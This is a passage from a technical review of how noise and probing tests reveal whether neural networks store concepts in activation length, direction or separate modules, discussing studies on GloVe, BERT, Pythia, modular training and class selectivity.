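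The roles that Liu and colleagues give to length and angle are also doubtful. In *Angular Visual Hardness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) call the earlier conjecture partially incorrect. They measured how easy an image is for people by the share of annotators who selected it as an example of its category. Across 29,987 ImageNet images, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with a score based on angles in ResNet-50, and 0.0017 with activation length. In the older networks AlexNet and VGG-19, however, length differed clearly between easy and hard images.

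Chen and colleagues also found that the angles stopped improving early in training, while the lengths and accuracy kept increasing. Longer activations have wider margins at the same angles, which is another reason to scale the noise to the activations when comparing checkpoints.

Later work uses a similar operator to make networks easier to interpret. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, use weights of length 1 and the output

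‖x‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ).

With B = 1 this is an ordinary product, and B = 2 matches LinearConv with the squared cosine. A larger B suppresses the output unless the input points almost exactly along the weights, so training pushes the weights to align with useful patterns in the input. For any one input, the whole network reduces to a single matrix, whose rows show which parts of the image support each output. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends the method to networks that process graphs. These explanations connect an output to parts of the input, but they do not show whether the network encodes two concepts separately.

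### Probing with noise

Decoupled networks build the distinction between length and direction into the architecture. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, instead test which of the two carries a concept in an existing representation. They studied GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, and BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend on context. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence and fitted probes for ten properties, in four conditions:

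1. Leave the vector intact.
2. Replace its length with a random one and keep its direction.
3. Replace its direction with a random one and keep its length.
4. Replace both.

They drew the random lengths uniformly between the smallest and largest lengths in the data. For a random direction, they drew every entry uniformly between the smallest and largest entries, then rescaled the new vector to the original vector's length. This noise completely erases an activation's length or direction, whereas the noise in earlier sections disturbs the activation by a chosen amount.

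They refitted and evaluated the probe 50 times in each condition and calculated a 99% confidence interval for the average score. They treated two scores as equal if their intervals overlapped. They also used two baselines, random predictions and a probe trained on random vectors. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for a two-valued concept is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.

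| Noise replaces | GloVe, sentence length | BERT, sentence length | BERT, swapped words | BERT, out-of-place word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9475 | 0.9733 | 0.9382 | 0.6401 |
| Length | 0.9384 | 0.9730 | 0.9371 | 0.6396 |
| Direction | 0.5481 | 0.5047 | 0.5560 | 0.5272 |
| Both | 0.5001 | 0.4997 | 0.4972 | 0.4997 |

The length of a GloVe sentence vector carries some information about how many words the sentence has. The probe's score stays above chance when the vector's direction is randomised, and falls to chance when its length is randomised too. But most of the information is in the direction, and removing the length lowers the score by less than one point. In BERT, vector length carries some information about whether two neighbouring words have been swapped and whether a word is out of place.

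Klubička and Kelleher do not count a small drop after replacing only the length as evidence that the length encodes a concept. With GloVe, such a drop also occurred for grammatical number and tense, where length alone was useless. They therefore rely on comparing the last two rows.

The paper's rule can make very small effects count as significant. The intervals cover variation between refits but not between samples of sentences, so they narrow as the number of refits grows. For example, GloVe's length counts as carrying information about which of 1,000 words a sentence contains because it scores 0.5040, against 0.5006 for random vectors. BERT's sentence-length score of 0.5047 also clears its baselines by this rule, though the paper does not include it among BERT's positive results.

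Averaging the word vectors probably explains much of the result for sentence length in GloVe. Differences between word vectors partly cancel in an average, and they cancel more in longer sentences. Longer sentences did have shorter vectors, with a correlation of −0.38. The information about sentence length in the vector's length may therefore come from the averaging rather than from GloVe's training.

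The probe in these experiments was a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 100 units. A linear probe would be a poor choice for condition 3. If the random directions are centred on zero, a long vector is as likely to fall on one side of the boundary as on the other, so a linear probe cannot detect length.

Even the nonlinear probe seems to miss much of the information in vector length. The length of BERT's vectors has a correlation of −0.32 with the label for swapped words. If the two classes are of equal size and the vector lengths in each are roughly normally distributed, ranking sentences by vector length alone would give an AUC of about 0.69, well above the probe's 0.556. For out-of-place words, the same calculation gives 0.63, against 0.527. The probe has to recover the length from 768 random entries, and it probably overfits them. Scores in condition 3 are therefore better read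 as lower limits on the information in vector length.

*Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2023), a follow-up study, may have missed an effect for this reason. It trained probes to detect whether a phrase such as "blow the whistle" was used literally or idiomatically. Vector length correlated with the label at about −0.18 in both GloVe and BERT, which by the same calculation is enough for an AUC of roughly 0.60. But the probes scored 0.501 and 0.499 when the direction was replaced. The correlation may also not have held for the test idioms, since the dataset had only 1,205 sentences and those idioms were absent from training. Klubička and colleagues leave the question open.

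A simpler design avoids the problem by fitting one probe to activations rescaled to length 1, fitting another to the length ‖h‖ alone, and comparing both with a probe fitted to the original activations.

Length had its largest effect in the vectors of single words. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) used a probe to predict from the vectors of two words, such as "north" and "direction", which word was more general. They compared GloVe vectors trained on ordinary text with those trained on random walks through WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by generality.

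| Noise replaces | Trained on ordinary text | Trained on WordNet walks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9327 | 0.8824 |
| Length | 0.9110 | 0.8435 |
| Direction | 0.5002 | 0.6621 |
| Both | 0.5000 | 0.5006 |

The training data therefore affects whether length carries a concept, even with the same algorithm. But that concept may not be generality here. Vector length often correlates with word frequency, and Klubička and Kelleher suspect that the random walks encode generality through how often words occur together. A probe that saw only one of the two words still scored 0.84, so much of the task can be solved without comparing them. The test finds a useful signal in the length, but it cannot separate generality from frequency, which is a nuisance variable here.

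### Perturbations matched in size

Probing with noise tests what information can be extracted from activations with a probe. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) instead tested what a language model itself relies on, by changing either the length or the direction of activations in the middle of the model and measuring how its output deteriorated.

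A fair comparison requires changes of equal size, so they moved the activation h by the same distance δ in both cases. To change its length, they multiplied h by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, chosen at random. To change its direction, they rotated h towards a random perpendicular direction by an angle θ with

cos θ = 1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²).

For an activation of length 20 and δ = 5, this means scaling by 1.25 or 0.75, or rotating by 14.4 degrees.

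Their main model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional activations with typical lengths of 15 to 25. They disturbed every token at each layer from 8 to 15 and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They measured the loss for next-word prediction on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. They also measured subject-verb agreement on 200 pairs of sentences, where the model is correct if it gives "the dogs run" a higher probability than "the dogs runs". At δ = 5 the results were:

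| Measure | Undisturbed | Length changed | Direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss (lower is better) | 4.11 | 4.81 | 7.86 |
| Agreement accuracy | 89.5% | 69.1% | 87.9% |

Changing direction increased the loss more than five times as much as changing length did. Agreement accuracy showed the opposite pattern, falling by 20.4 points when length changed and by 1.6 points when direction changed. At δ = 1, changing direction affected the loss about 43 times as much as changing length did. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, this ratio was 24 at δ = 5.

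Vardhan and Teja call this a double dissociation. But the two disturbances do not remove separate parts of the network, and larger changes of either kind worsened performance on both tasks. At δ = 10, changing direction also reduced agreement accuracy by 12.4 points.

Normalisation layers help to explain why length matters less for prediction. Before each block of a Pythia model, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the activation by 1.25 therefore leaves the block's input practically unchanged. The scaling still has an indirect effect, because the block adds an output of normal size to a residual stream that is 25% larger, so that output makes up a smaller share of the total. A rotation, by contrast, changes the input to every later block.

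The two disturbances also stop being equal in size after the first disturbed layer. By layer 15, changing direction had moved the activations by 35.9 on average, and changing length had moved them by 12.7. By the last layer, the distances were 123.8 and 38.9. Some of the difference in loss therefore reflects how the network amplifies each change. This amplification is informative about the network, but it weakens the claim that the two disturbances were matched in size.

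To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja restored the outputs of some components to their undisturbed values and measured how much of the extra loss disappeared:

| Restored outputs | Damage from length repaired | Damage from direction repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.2% | 28.4% |
| LayerNorm, layers 8–15 | 29.9% | 13.7% |

They infer that direction acts more through attention and length more through normalisation, but neither pathway explains most of the effect. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs gives every block in layers 8 to 15 its normal input, so the remaining 70% or more of the damage must reach later layers through the residual stream.

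The agreement result is harder to explain. Vardhan and Teja point out that tokens deeper in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have longer activations, and that changing the lengths reduced this correlation from 0.142 to 0.036. But a correlation of 0.142 accounts for only 2% of the variance, so it is a weak explanation for a 20-point drop. The random choice between scaling up and scaling down could also have caused the drop. If the two sentences in a pair are scaled differently, the difference in scaling can change which one has the higher probability for reasons unrelated to grammar.

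The pattern does not hold across architectures. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, changing direction again did more damage to prediction, but restoring attention repaired more of the damage from changing length. In TinyLlama-1.1B, changing length increased the loss about five times as much as changing direction. Vardhan and Teja suggest that this is because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. However, RMSNorm also cancels a positive scaling, so the formula alone cannot explain the reversal. Because δ is an absolute distance, the reversal could also occur if TinyLlama's activations are shorter. Shortening an activation by δ almost erases it if δ is close to its length, and reverses its direction if δ is larger. The largest setting in Pythia has the same problem, since δ = 20 exceeds the length of some activations.

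The same study's results for a part-of-speech probe may be the most useful ones for anyone who runs noise tests. The probe scored 82.3% on intact activations, 81.6% on direction alone and 29.7% on length alone, with chance at 16.7%. After an angular disturbance, the direction probe still scored 79.9%, even though such disturbances severely damaged the model's predictions. A probe can therefore remain accurate when the network no longer works properly.

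### What targeted noise can locate

Replacing or changing one component can show whether a concept is readable from length, from direction or from both, and whether the network depends on that component. These tests cannot show that two concepts in the same component are separate. Length is a single number, so if it encodes several concepts, as it does in GloVe, they must share it. Direction has one fewer degree of freedom than the layer has neurons, so it can encode almost any arrangement of concepts, including heavily overlapping ones.

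Removing length can even hide an overlap. In the earlier two-neuron example, noise with s = 0.2 does far more harm when the sentiment and tense directions are 10 degrees apart than when they are orthogonal. If both concepts take the values +1 and −1, activations in the overlapping layout have length 1.99 when the values agree and only 0.17 when they differ. The extra harm comes from these short activations.

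Rescaling every activation to length 1 makes the two layouts identical except for a rotation. The sum and difference of two vectors of equal length are always perpendicular, so the four possible activations end up spaced 90 degrees apart in both layouts. The best linear probe in each has a margin of 0.71 and an accuracy above 99.9% at s = 0.2. Normalising activations before a noise test can therefore remove the difference that the test is meant to detect, so anyone who does this should also report the result without normalisation.

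## Whether noise drives networks towards separate parts

The tests so far add noise to a network after training. Noise during training can also change how a network organises its computations. If it reliably produced separate parts, that would be a reason to expect them in a robust network. Some kinds of noise produce separate parts. Probing tests usually use isotropic noise on the activations, which did not produce them in the most direct experiment.

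### Four independent functions

Qian and colleagues trained small networks on a task with an obvious modular solution. Each network received four numbers, x₁ to x₄, drawn independently between −2 and 2, and had to output f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), f₃(x₃) and f₄(x₄), where each f was a random nonlinear function. A modular network processes each number in its own group of neurons. A mixed network can be just as accurate if its later layers undo the mixing done by earlier ones, and there are far more ways to build a mixed network than a modular one.

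The networks had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons. The neurons used a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. During training, each neuron's activation h received Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance

σ²|h|^α,

with σ = 0.1. The exponent α controls how the noise depends on activity:

| α | Name | Noise in a neuron |
|---|---|---|
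| 0 | Additive | The same at every level of activity |
| 1 | Poisson-like | Variance grows in proportion to activity |
| 2 | Multiplicative | Standard deviation grows in proportion to activity |

To count modules, Qian and colleagues compared the sizes of the incoming weights of the neurons in each layer and treated neurons with similar weights as connected. They then calculated the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix with one eigenvalue near zero for each separate group of neurons. Four eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump towards one, indicate four modules.

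This pattern appeared for α = 1 and α = 2 but not for α = 0, which is additive noise. Most probing tests use this kind of noise. It is isotropic, so training with it left the networks mixed. Training with 5% dropout did produce modules, because the variance of dropout noise grows with the square of the activation.

In networks with little spare capacity, stronger multiplicative noise made the modules clearer but also raised the test error, even with the noise switched off. The main experiments used a noise level that roughly balanced these two effects.

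### Why additive noise leaves mixing alone

Consider a hidden layer with activation h that feeds a linear output y = Wh + b. Noise η in the hidden layer adds an error of Wη to the output. The noise has mean zero and is independent across neurons, so the expected squared error rises by

ΔL = σ² Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² |hⱼ|^α,

where wⱼ contains the outgoing weights of neuron j. Training under noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise and adding this penalty.

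For α = 0, the penalty doesn't depend on the activations. It is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is an L2 penalty, the same as weight decay. Rotating h and W together changes neither the output nor this sum, so mixing doesn't increase the penalty. A network can't rotate its activations as freely in a nonlinear layer. Qian and colleagues therefore only conjecture the general claim that L2 penalties never drive modularity. Their simulations with additive noise and with an explicit L2 penalty are consistent with it.

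A network can also reduce the penalty for additive noise without separating anything, by making its activations larger. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but cuts the neuron's contribution to ΔL to a quarter. Enlarging activations is the easiest response to additive noise unless weight decay or another constraint prevents it. This rescaling doesn't change the penalty for multiplicative noise, because that noise grows with the activation.

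### The cancellation argument

The inference from noise to separate storage rests on the idea that noise upsets the cancellations in a mixed network. Qian and colleagues express this by writing a mixed network's first output as

y₁ = f₁(x₁) + g₁(x₂, x₃, x₄).

where g₁ is zero on clean activations. Under noise it is not, so y₁ acquires an error that depends on irrelevant inputs.

Whether this happens depends on the noise. Take a linear network that has to output x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. It can store them in two dedicated neurons, or in two mixed neurons with activations (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = 2.83 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = −1.41. In the mixed network, the first output is the sum of the neurons divided by √2, and the contributions of x₂ cancel. With σ = 1, the noise variance in the two outputs is:

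| Noise | Dedicated neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Poisson-like | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2.1 + 2.1 = 4.2 |
| Multiplicative | 1 + 9 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Under additive noise, x₂ has no effect on the noise in the first output, so the cancellation does not add to it. Under multiplicative noise, the large value of x₂ raises the variance in the first output from 1 to 5, as predicted. But mixing also lowers the variance in the second output from 9 to 5, so it moves error from one output to the other without changing the total.

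This fits a control experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which a linear network trained to copy its four inputs under multiplicative noise did not become modular. For Poisson-like noise, the comparison depends on the data. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 3, the totals are 3 for dedicated neurons and 4.2 for mixed ones, but if both inputs are 3, the totals are 6 and 4.2. Inputs that are rarely active together therefore favour separation. Qian and colleagues confirmed that a linear network trained under Poisson-like noise became modular when only one input was active at a time.

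### The role of ReLU and of the data's range

Multiplicative noise produces modules only when there is a nonlinearity. As a simplified example of one way this can happen, suppose that activations cannot be negative and that x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A dedicated neuron must add a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, which gives it a mean squared activation of 1 + ⅓. A mixed neuron ranges from −√2 to √2, so it must add √2, and its mean squared activation is 2 + ⅓. Mixing therefore raises the total penalty from 2.7σ² for two dedicated neurons to 4.7σ² for two mixed ones.

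The result reverses if the two variables never take extreme values together. If the data fill only the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, the mixed neurons range from −0.71 to 0.71 and need a smaller constant than the dedicated ones. The penalty is then 1.3σ² with mixing and 2.3σ² without. Dorrell and colleagues prove more generally that, under a penalty on squared activity, the best representation is modular if every combination of the variables' extreme values occurs in the data. Their theory does not include noise, so finding modules does not show that noise produced them.

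In Qian and colleagues' approximation, the slope of the activation function multiplies the penalty on a neuron's weights. Sigmoid and tanh neurons level off at large inputs, where the slope is close to zero and the penalty almost disappears. As expected, networks with either function were less modular than networks with ReLU neurons.

They tested this by replacing the noise with a penalty. Their weighted-activity regulariser, the sum of ‖wⱼ‖²hⱼ² over all neurons and layers, produced modules in networks trained without noise. Penalising activity alone also produced modules but left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted version avoids this because it barely penalises neurons with small outgoing weights, so they can become active again.

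Networks trained with the regulariser still mixed variables where the task required it. In one version, the task rotated x₂ and x₃ by 45 degrees before applying the functions to them. The first layer then had three modules, one of which combined x₂ and x₃, and the later layers had four. When the task instead rotated two of the functions' outputs, the network kept four modules until the last layer and mixed only there. Because a network can be modular in one layer and mixed in another, any description of it as modular has to specify the layer.

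### How much data modules need

A network can learn that f₁ ignores x₂ only if the training data contain evidence of it. Qian and colleagues varied the number of functions, D, and measured how many different training examples the regulariser needed to produce D modules. The number of examples grew exponentially with D.

Their explanation is that the network has to estimate how each output changes with each input. This takes at least D examples close to one another, and the number of small neighbourhoods that need such examples grows exponentially with D. If one dimension needs m neighbourhoods, D dimensions need about

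βD·m^D

examples, where β is a constant above 1 that allows for errors in the estimates. With m = 5, this gives 2,500β examples for four functions and about 98 million β for ten. A learner that already knew the functions were independent could learn each one separately and would need only about as many examples as a single function requires.

These figures apply to flexible networks that have to discover an unknown structure, and to functions of independent continuous inputs. Applying them to the concepts in a language model would be speculative. But they show that even suitable noise may not produce modules if there is too little data.

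### The comparison at test time

Qian and colleagues also tested whether the modular networks were more robust. They trained one set of networks with the weighted-activity regulariser and another with an L2 penalty, then added multiplicative noise to both at test time. With enough training data, the first set had lower error. This advantage and the modules appeared at about the same amount of data.

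This is the study's most direct evidence for a link between modules and robustness, but the comparison has a confound. The regulariser is derived from the error that multiplicative noise causes, so it should reduce that error whether or not modules form. Comparing modular and mixed networks with equal values of the regulariser would isolate the modules' contribution. The test also used multiplicative noise and measured the network's own output, so it does not show how a linear probe would perform under isotropic noise.

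### Noise on the inputs and on the weights

While Qian and colleagues started from noise and looked for structure, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described every solution to a task and worked out which ones are robust. They studied two-layer linear networks, which compute y = W₂W₁x with hidden activation h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation but not the output. This leaves so much freedom that they could arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved the task perfectly.

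Noise on the input passes through both layers and changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, where ξ is the noise vector. If each component has variance σ², the expected squared error rises by

σ²‖W₂W₁‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. Only the product W₂W₁ appears in this expression, and Q does not change the product. The solutions most robust to input noise are therefore those with the smallest overall map, and they allow almost any hidden representation. Good performance on new data does not restrict the hidden layer either.

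Noise on the weights has a different effect. Random changes to W₂ multiply the hidden activations, so they do more damage when those activations are large. Random changes to W₁ pass through W₂, so they do more damage when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is, up to a constant, proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the inputs. Minimising this sum fixes the hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues call the result task-specific, because the training data alone determine how similar the hidden activations of any two inputs are.

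The three layouts of sentiment and tense from the start of the report illustrate the difference. Suppose that the two concepts are independent inputs with variance 1 and that the network has to output both. The costs, with activity averaged over inputs, are:

| Layout | Input noise | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Own neurons | 2 | 4 |
| Orthogonal directions | 2 | 4 |
| Directions 10° apart | 2 | 68 |

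Rescaling the third layout can lower its weight-noise penalty to 23, which is still almost six times that of the other layouts. Robustness to weight noise therefore rules out heavily overlapping directions in this example, but it cannot distinguish dedicated neurons from a rotated code.

Even whether the hidden directions are orthogonal depends on the task. If the network has to output a and a + b instead of a and b, the representation most robust to weight noise puts the hidden directions of a and b about 66 degrees apart. Task-specific representations match the task's structure, and they are disentangled only if the task treats the concepts separately.

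No comparable theory covers all solutions of a nonlinear network, so Braun and colleagues tested selected changes that preserve a network's function. They trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, using eight random initialisations, and then modified them in four ways:

| Modification | Harmful under input noise? | Harmful under weight noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale neurons' incoming and outgoing weights in opposite ways | No | Yes |
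| Add neurons with arbitrary inputs and no outgoing weights | No | Yes |
| Duplicate neurons and halve their outgoing weights | No | Yes, but less |
| Change weights from input directions that the data never use | Yes | No |

The results match the linear theory. Weight noise gives the useless neurons in the second row outgoing connections, which carry their activity to the output. Duplicates do less harm because their errors partly average out. In a separate demonstration, the researchers reshaped the hidden activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. The nonlinear experiments therefore confirm that very different hidden layers can produce the same predictions, but they cover only a few of the possible changes.

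### Noisy evidence and many tasks

Noise in the data can also favour disentangled representations if a network has to perform several tasks at once. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves this for networks that accumulate evidence over time. The network receives a series of noisy observations of a hidden state with D factors, such as the amounts of food and water at a location. Each task is to decide which side of a straight boundary the state lies on.

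The theorem has four main conditions:

- The network gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question, given the observations so far.
- The observations contain noise.
- There are at least D questions, and their boundaries together constrain all D factors.
- Different states produce different observations before the noise, although the mapping may be highly nonlinear.

Under these conditions, the network's internal state must contain the best estimate of all D factors, because each probability depends on the estimate's distance from a boundary. With one observation and a noise level of 0.2, an estimate 0.1 from a boundary gives a probability of 0.69, and an estimate 0.3 away gives 0.93. Without noise, both probabilities would be 1, and the distance could not be recovered from them. Distances to enough boundaries determine the estimate's position, much as distances to several landmarks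 determine a person's position on a map.

A linear probe can read the factors if the network's output function is close to a sigmoid. If the boundaries are random and far outnumber the factors, the factors' directions also become nearly orthogonal. In the theory, each factor's direction is a list of how strongly that factor affects each question, and two random lists have a typical cosine of about one over the square root of the number of questions. With 24 questions, the cosine is about 0.2, which is an angle of 78 degrees. The directions would overlap more if the questions mostly rewarded food and water together.

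Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step, on problems with two factors. A fixed random network first scrambled the noisy observations. After training, they fitted a linear probe to the recurrent networks' internal states from three quadrants of the factor space and tested it on the fourth. The median R² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a probe trained on all four quadrants. The directions of the two factors approached a right angle as the number of tasks grew.

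GPT-2-style transformers learned nearly orthogonal directions for the factors even when there were only as many tasks as factors. In experiments with more factors, probes generalised poorly when there were fewer tasks than factors and improved once the tasks matched or outnumbered the factors. The transformers improved more reliably than the recurrent networks.

In these experiments, recurrent networks trained with noise developed a two-dimensional sheet of stable states, which can hold any combination of the two factors, but a network trained without noise did not. Stronger training noise also helped the probes generalise to the unseen quadrant, even though it lowered the network's accuracy during training. With more noise, training on 3 tasks could work as well as training on 12.

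Individual neurons in the recurrent networks and the transformers still responded to both factors. The theorem therefore concerns directions, and Vafidis and colleagues argue that defining disentanglement by single neurons would miss this structure.

Their result depends on the tasks as much as on the noise. If the only task is to decide whether x₁ + x₂ is positive, an optimal network needs to keep only an estimate of the sum. Such a network would handle noisy evidence as well as any network could, but no probe could recover x₁ and x₂ separately from it. Training noise makes the network represent how far an input is from a boundary, and the variety of tasks determines which factors it has to represent.

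### When noise produces mixing or redundancy

Noise can also encourage mixed neurons, which respond to unrelated features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) use theory and experiments to show that such neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random initial weights sometimes make the same neuron the best match for two features, and training then strengthens both connections. They also identify regularisation and neural noise as causes.

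Such accidents can affect many features even if they are uncommon. If each of 256 features is initially tied most strongly to a random one of 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs will share a neuron. Training may separate some of them, especially if the features often occur together. Other explanations for mixed neurons are also hard to compare. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much rotation, redundancy caused by training noise, and limited capacity each contribute in a trained model.

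Redundancy is another way for a network to adapt to noise. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, used simulated evolution to find networks of on-off nodes that worked even though noise flipped each node with a probability of about 1% at every step. For simple tasks such as AND, which means detecting whether both inputs are on, more than 80% of 150 evolved populations had an error rate below that of a single node. The median error rate was almost ten times lower than the noise rate.

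Most of these networks stored the answer in an error-correcting code, in which the patterns for "yes" and "no" differed at almost every node. If a few nodes flipped, the answer was still recognisable, so the network could restore the correct pattern, which it did within a step or two. Modules, which also used error-correcting codes, appeared when the task combined several simple computations. The networks were therefore robust because they spread each answer over many nodes, and their division into modules followed the structure of the task.

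The finding that additive noise has no effect on individual neurons also has an exception. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean images from copies with added isotropic Gaussian noise. As the noise increased, each image activated fewer neurons, and many neurons specialised in distinct features such as edges.

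Their explanation is that a ReLU neuron can block noise by staying well below its threshold, so neurons learn negative biases and switch on only for features that drive them strongly. Weak-noise theory does not capture this effect because it replaces the noise with a smooth penalty on the network's sensitivity. Training with that penalty alone did not produce sparse activity. The networks of Qian and colleagues may have behaved differently because their noise was weak and their leaky neurons never switched off completely.

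Additive noise can thus favour specialised neurons if it is strong enough and passes through a threshold. But a neuron that detects one kind of edge does not necessarily separate the concepts a researcher wants to probe, and Bricken and colleagues did not test whether their neurons did.

### From robust networks to separate parts

The training experiments estimate how often a certain kind of noise produces modules. But to judge a finished network, we need to know how often robust networks are modular, which also depends on how common modular networks are and how often mixed networks are robust.

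Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that 20% of the networks under consideration store a concept separately and that 90% of those pass a noise test. The probability that a network which passes has separate storage is then

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q),

where q is the share of mixed networks that also pass.

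| Mixed networks that pass (q) | Probability of separate storage after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

If mixed networks rarely pass the test, passing is strong evidence that a network has separate parts. But if 60% of mixed networks pass, a pass raises the probability of separate parts only from 20% to 27%, or to 29% if every network with separate parts passes. Better evidence that networks with separate parts are robust therefore can't make the test strong evidence while mixed networks are often robust too.

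Under isotropic noise, an optimally fitted probe is equally accurate on dedicated neurons and on a rotated version of the same code. The two therefore pass at the same rate, and passing cannot change the odds between them. For overlapping directions, the pass rate depends on amplitude and redundancy, but researchers have not measured this rate across a representative set of trained networks. It could be high, because larger activations can make up for considerable overlap.

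A fixed probe with wide margins will pass the test at many levels of isotropic noise for the same reason, so repeating the test at ten levels does not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

A starting probability of 20% may be too high for networks trained without activity-dependent noise or a suitable regulariser, since Qian and colleagues' networks stayed mixed when they had neither. With a starting probability of 5% and q = 60%, a pass raises it to only about 7%. The starting probability could reasonably be higher for a network known to have been trained with dropout on a modular task, but that information comes from the training history, not the noise test.

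The inference currently lacks an estimate of q. Researchers could get one by training many networks on a task with a known structure, sorting them into modular and mixed by a method that does not use noise, and giving them all the same noise test. If 90% of the modular networks and 20% of the mixed ones passed, a pass would raise the probability that a network is modular from, say, 20% to 53%. The estimate would apply only to similar networks, tasks and noise.

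## Whether specialised units tolerate noise better

If storing concepts separately makes networks robust, networks whose units each respond to one concept should tolerate noise better than networks whose units respond to many. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers, with conflicting results. Studies from 2018 and 2020 linked robustness to less specialised units, while a 2025 study linked it to more specialised ones. None of these studies added noise to activations while changing only how specialised the units were.

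### Early evidence against specialised units

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) measured how much image classifiers rely on individual units. A unit here is either a neuron or a feature map, which holds one filter's responses across the image. The researchers set more and more units to zero, in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell.

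Morcos and colleagues first compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly shuffled labels, which had to memorise the shuffled ones. The memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer units were removed. They were also more fragile when the researchers added Gaussian noise to every unit, scaled to that unit's own variance. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random disturbance is more likely to affect something the network needs. Narrow margins could also explain the result, because a network that gives similar images arbitrary labels has to draw its decision boundaries close to those images.

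Memorisation did not fully explain the differences in robustness. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and correctly labelled training images, the five that generalised best withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

To measure specialisation, they used a selectivity index,

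(a − b)/(a + b),

where a is a unit's average activity for the class that drives it most and b is its average activity for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its rank correlation with the damage from removing a unit was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units there tended to matter less.

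Later work has qualified this finding. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes a study in which removing selective units lowered accuracy for some classes and raised it for others, so the damage might not show in overall accuracy. Another study found that removing selective units did more harm than removing other units. In the 2023 paper's own experiments, suppressing selectivity in the first epochs of training impaired learning.

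### Making units more or less selective

Comparing units within a network cannot show what would happen if the whole network were more selective. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, therefore changed selectivity directly by training networks with the loss

cross-entropy − α · SI,

where SI is the average selectivity index over all convolutional layers. A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α they trained 20 copies of the two smaller networks and five of ResNet50.

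Penalising selectivity improved the networks' accuracy on images with natural corruptions, such as shot noise (a kind of random pixel noise) and changes in brightness or contrast. ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images was 13.5% without the regulariser and 17% with α = −2. Accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in ResNet50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet20. Rewarding selectivity had little effect on ResNet18 up to α = 1 and lowered accuracy beyond that.

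The regulariser also changes accuracy on clean images, so the researchers repeated the analysis with corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and low selectivity still helped. An earlier version of the study, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), reports an improvement on this measure for 12 of 15 corruptions in ResNet18 and 15 of 19 in ResNet20. The harm from high selectivity was less clear, because it disappeared in ResNet18 after this correction.

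Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. The more selective networks kept higher accuracy under all but the weakest direct attacks. Part of this advantage remained under attacks transferred from an unregularised network, so less useful gradients do not fully explain it. Training on adversarial images, in turn, made units more selective, while training with a method that improves robustness to corruption made them less selective.

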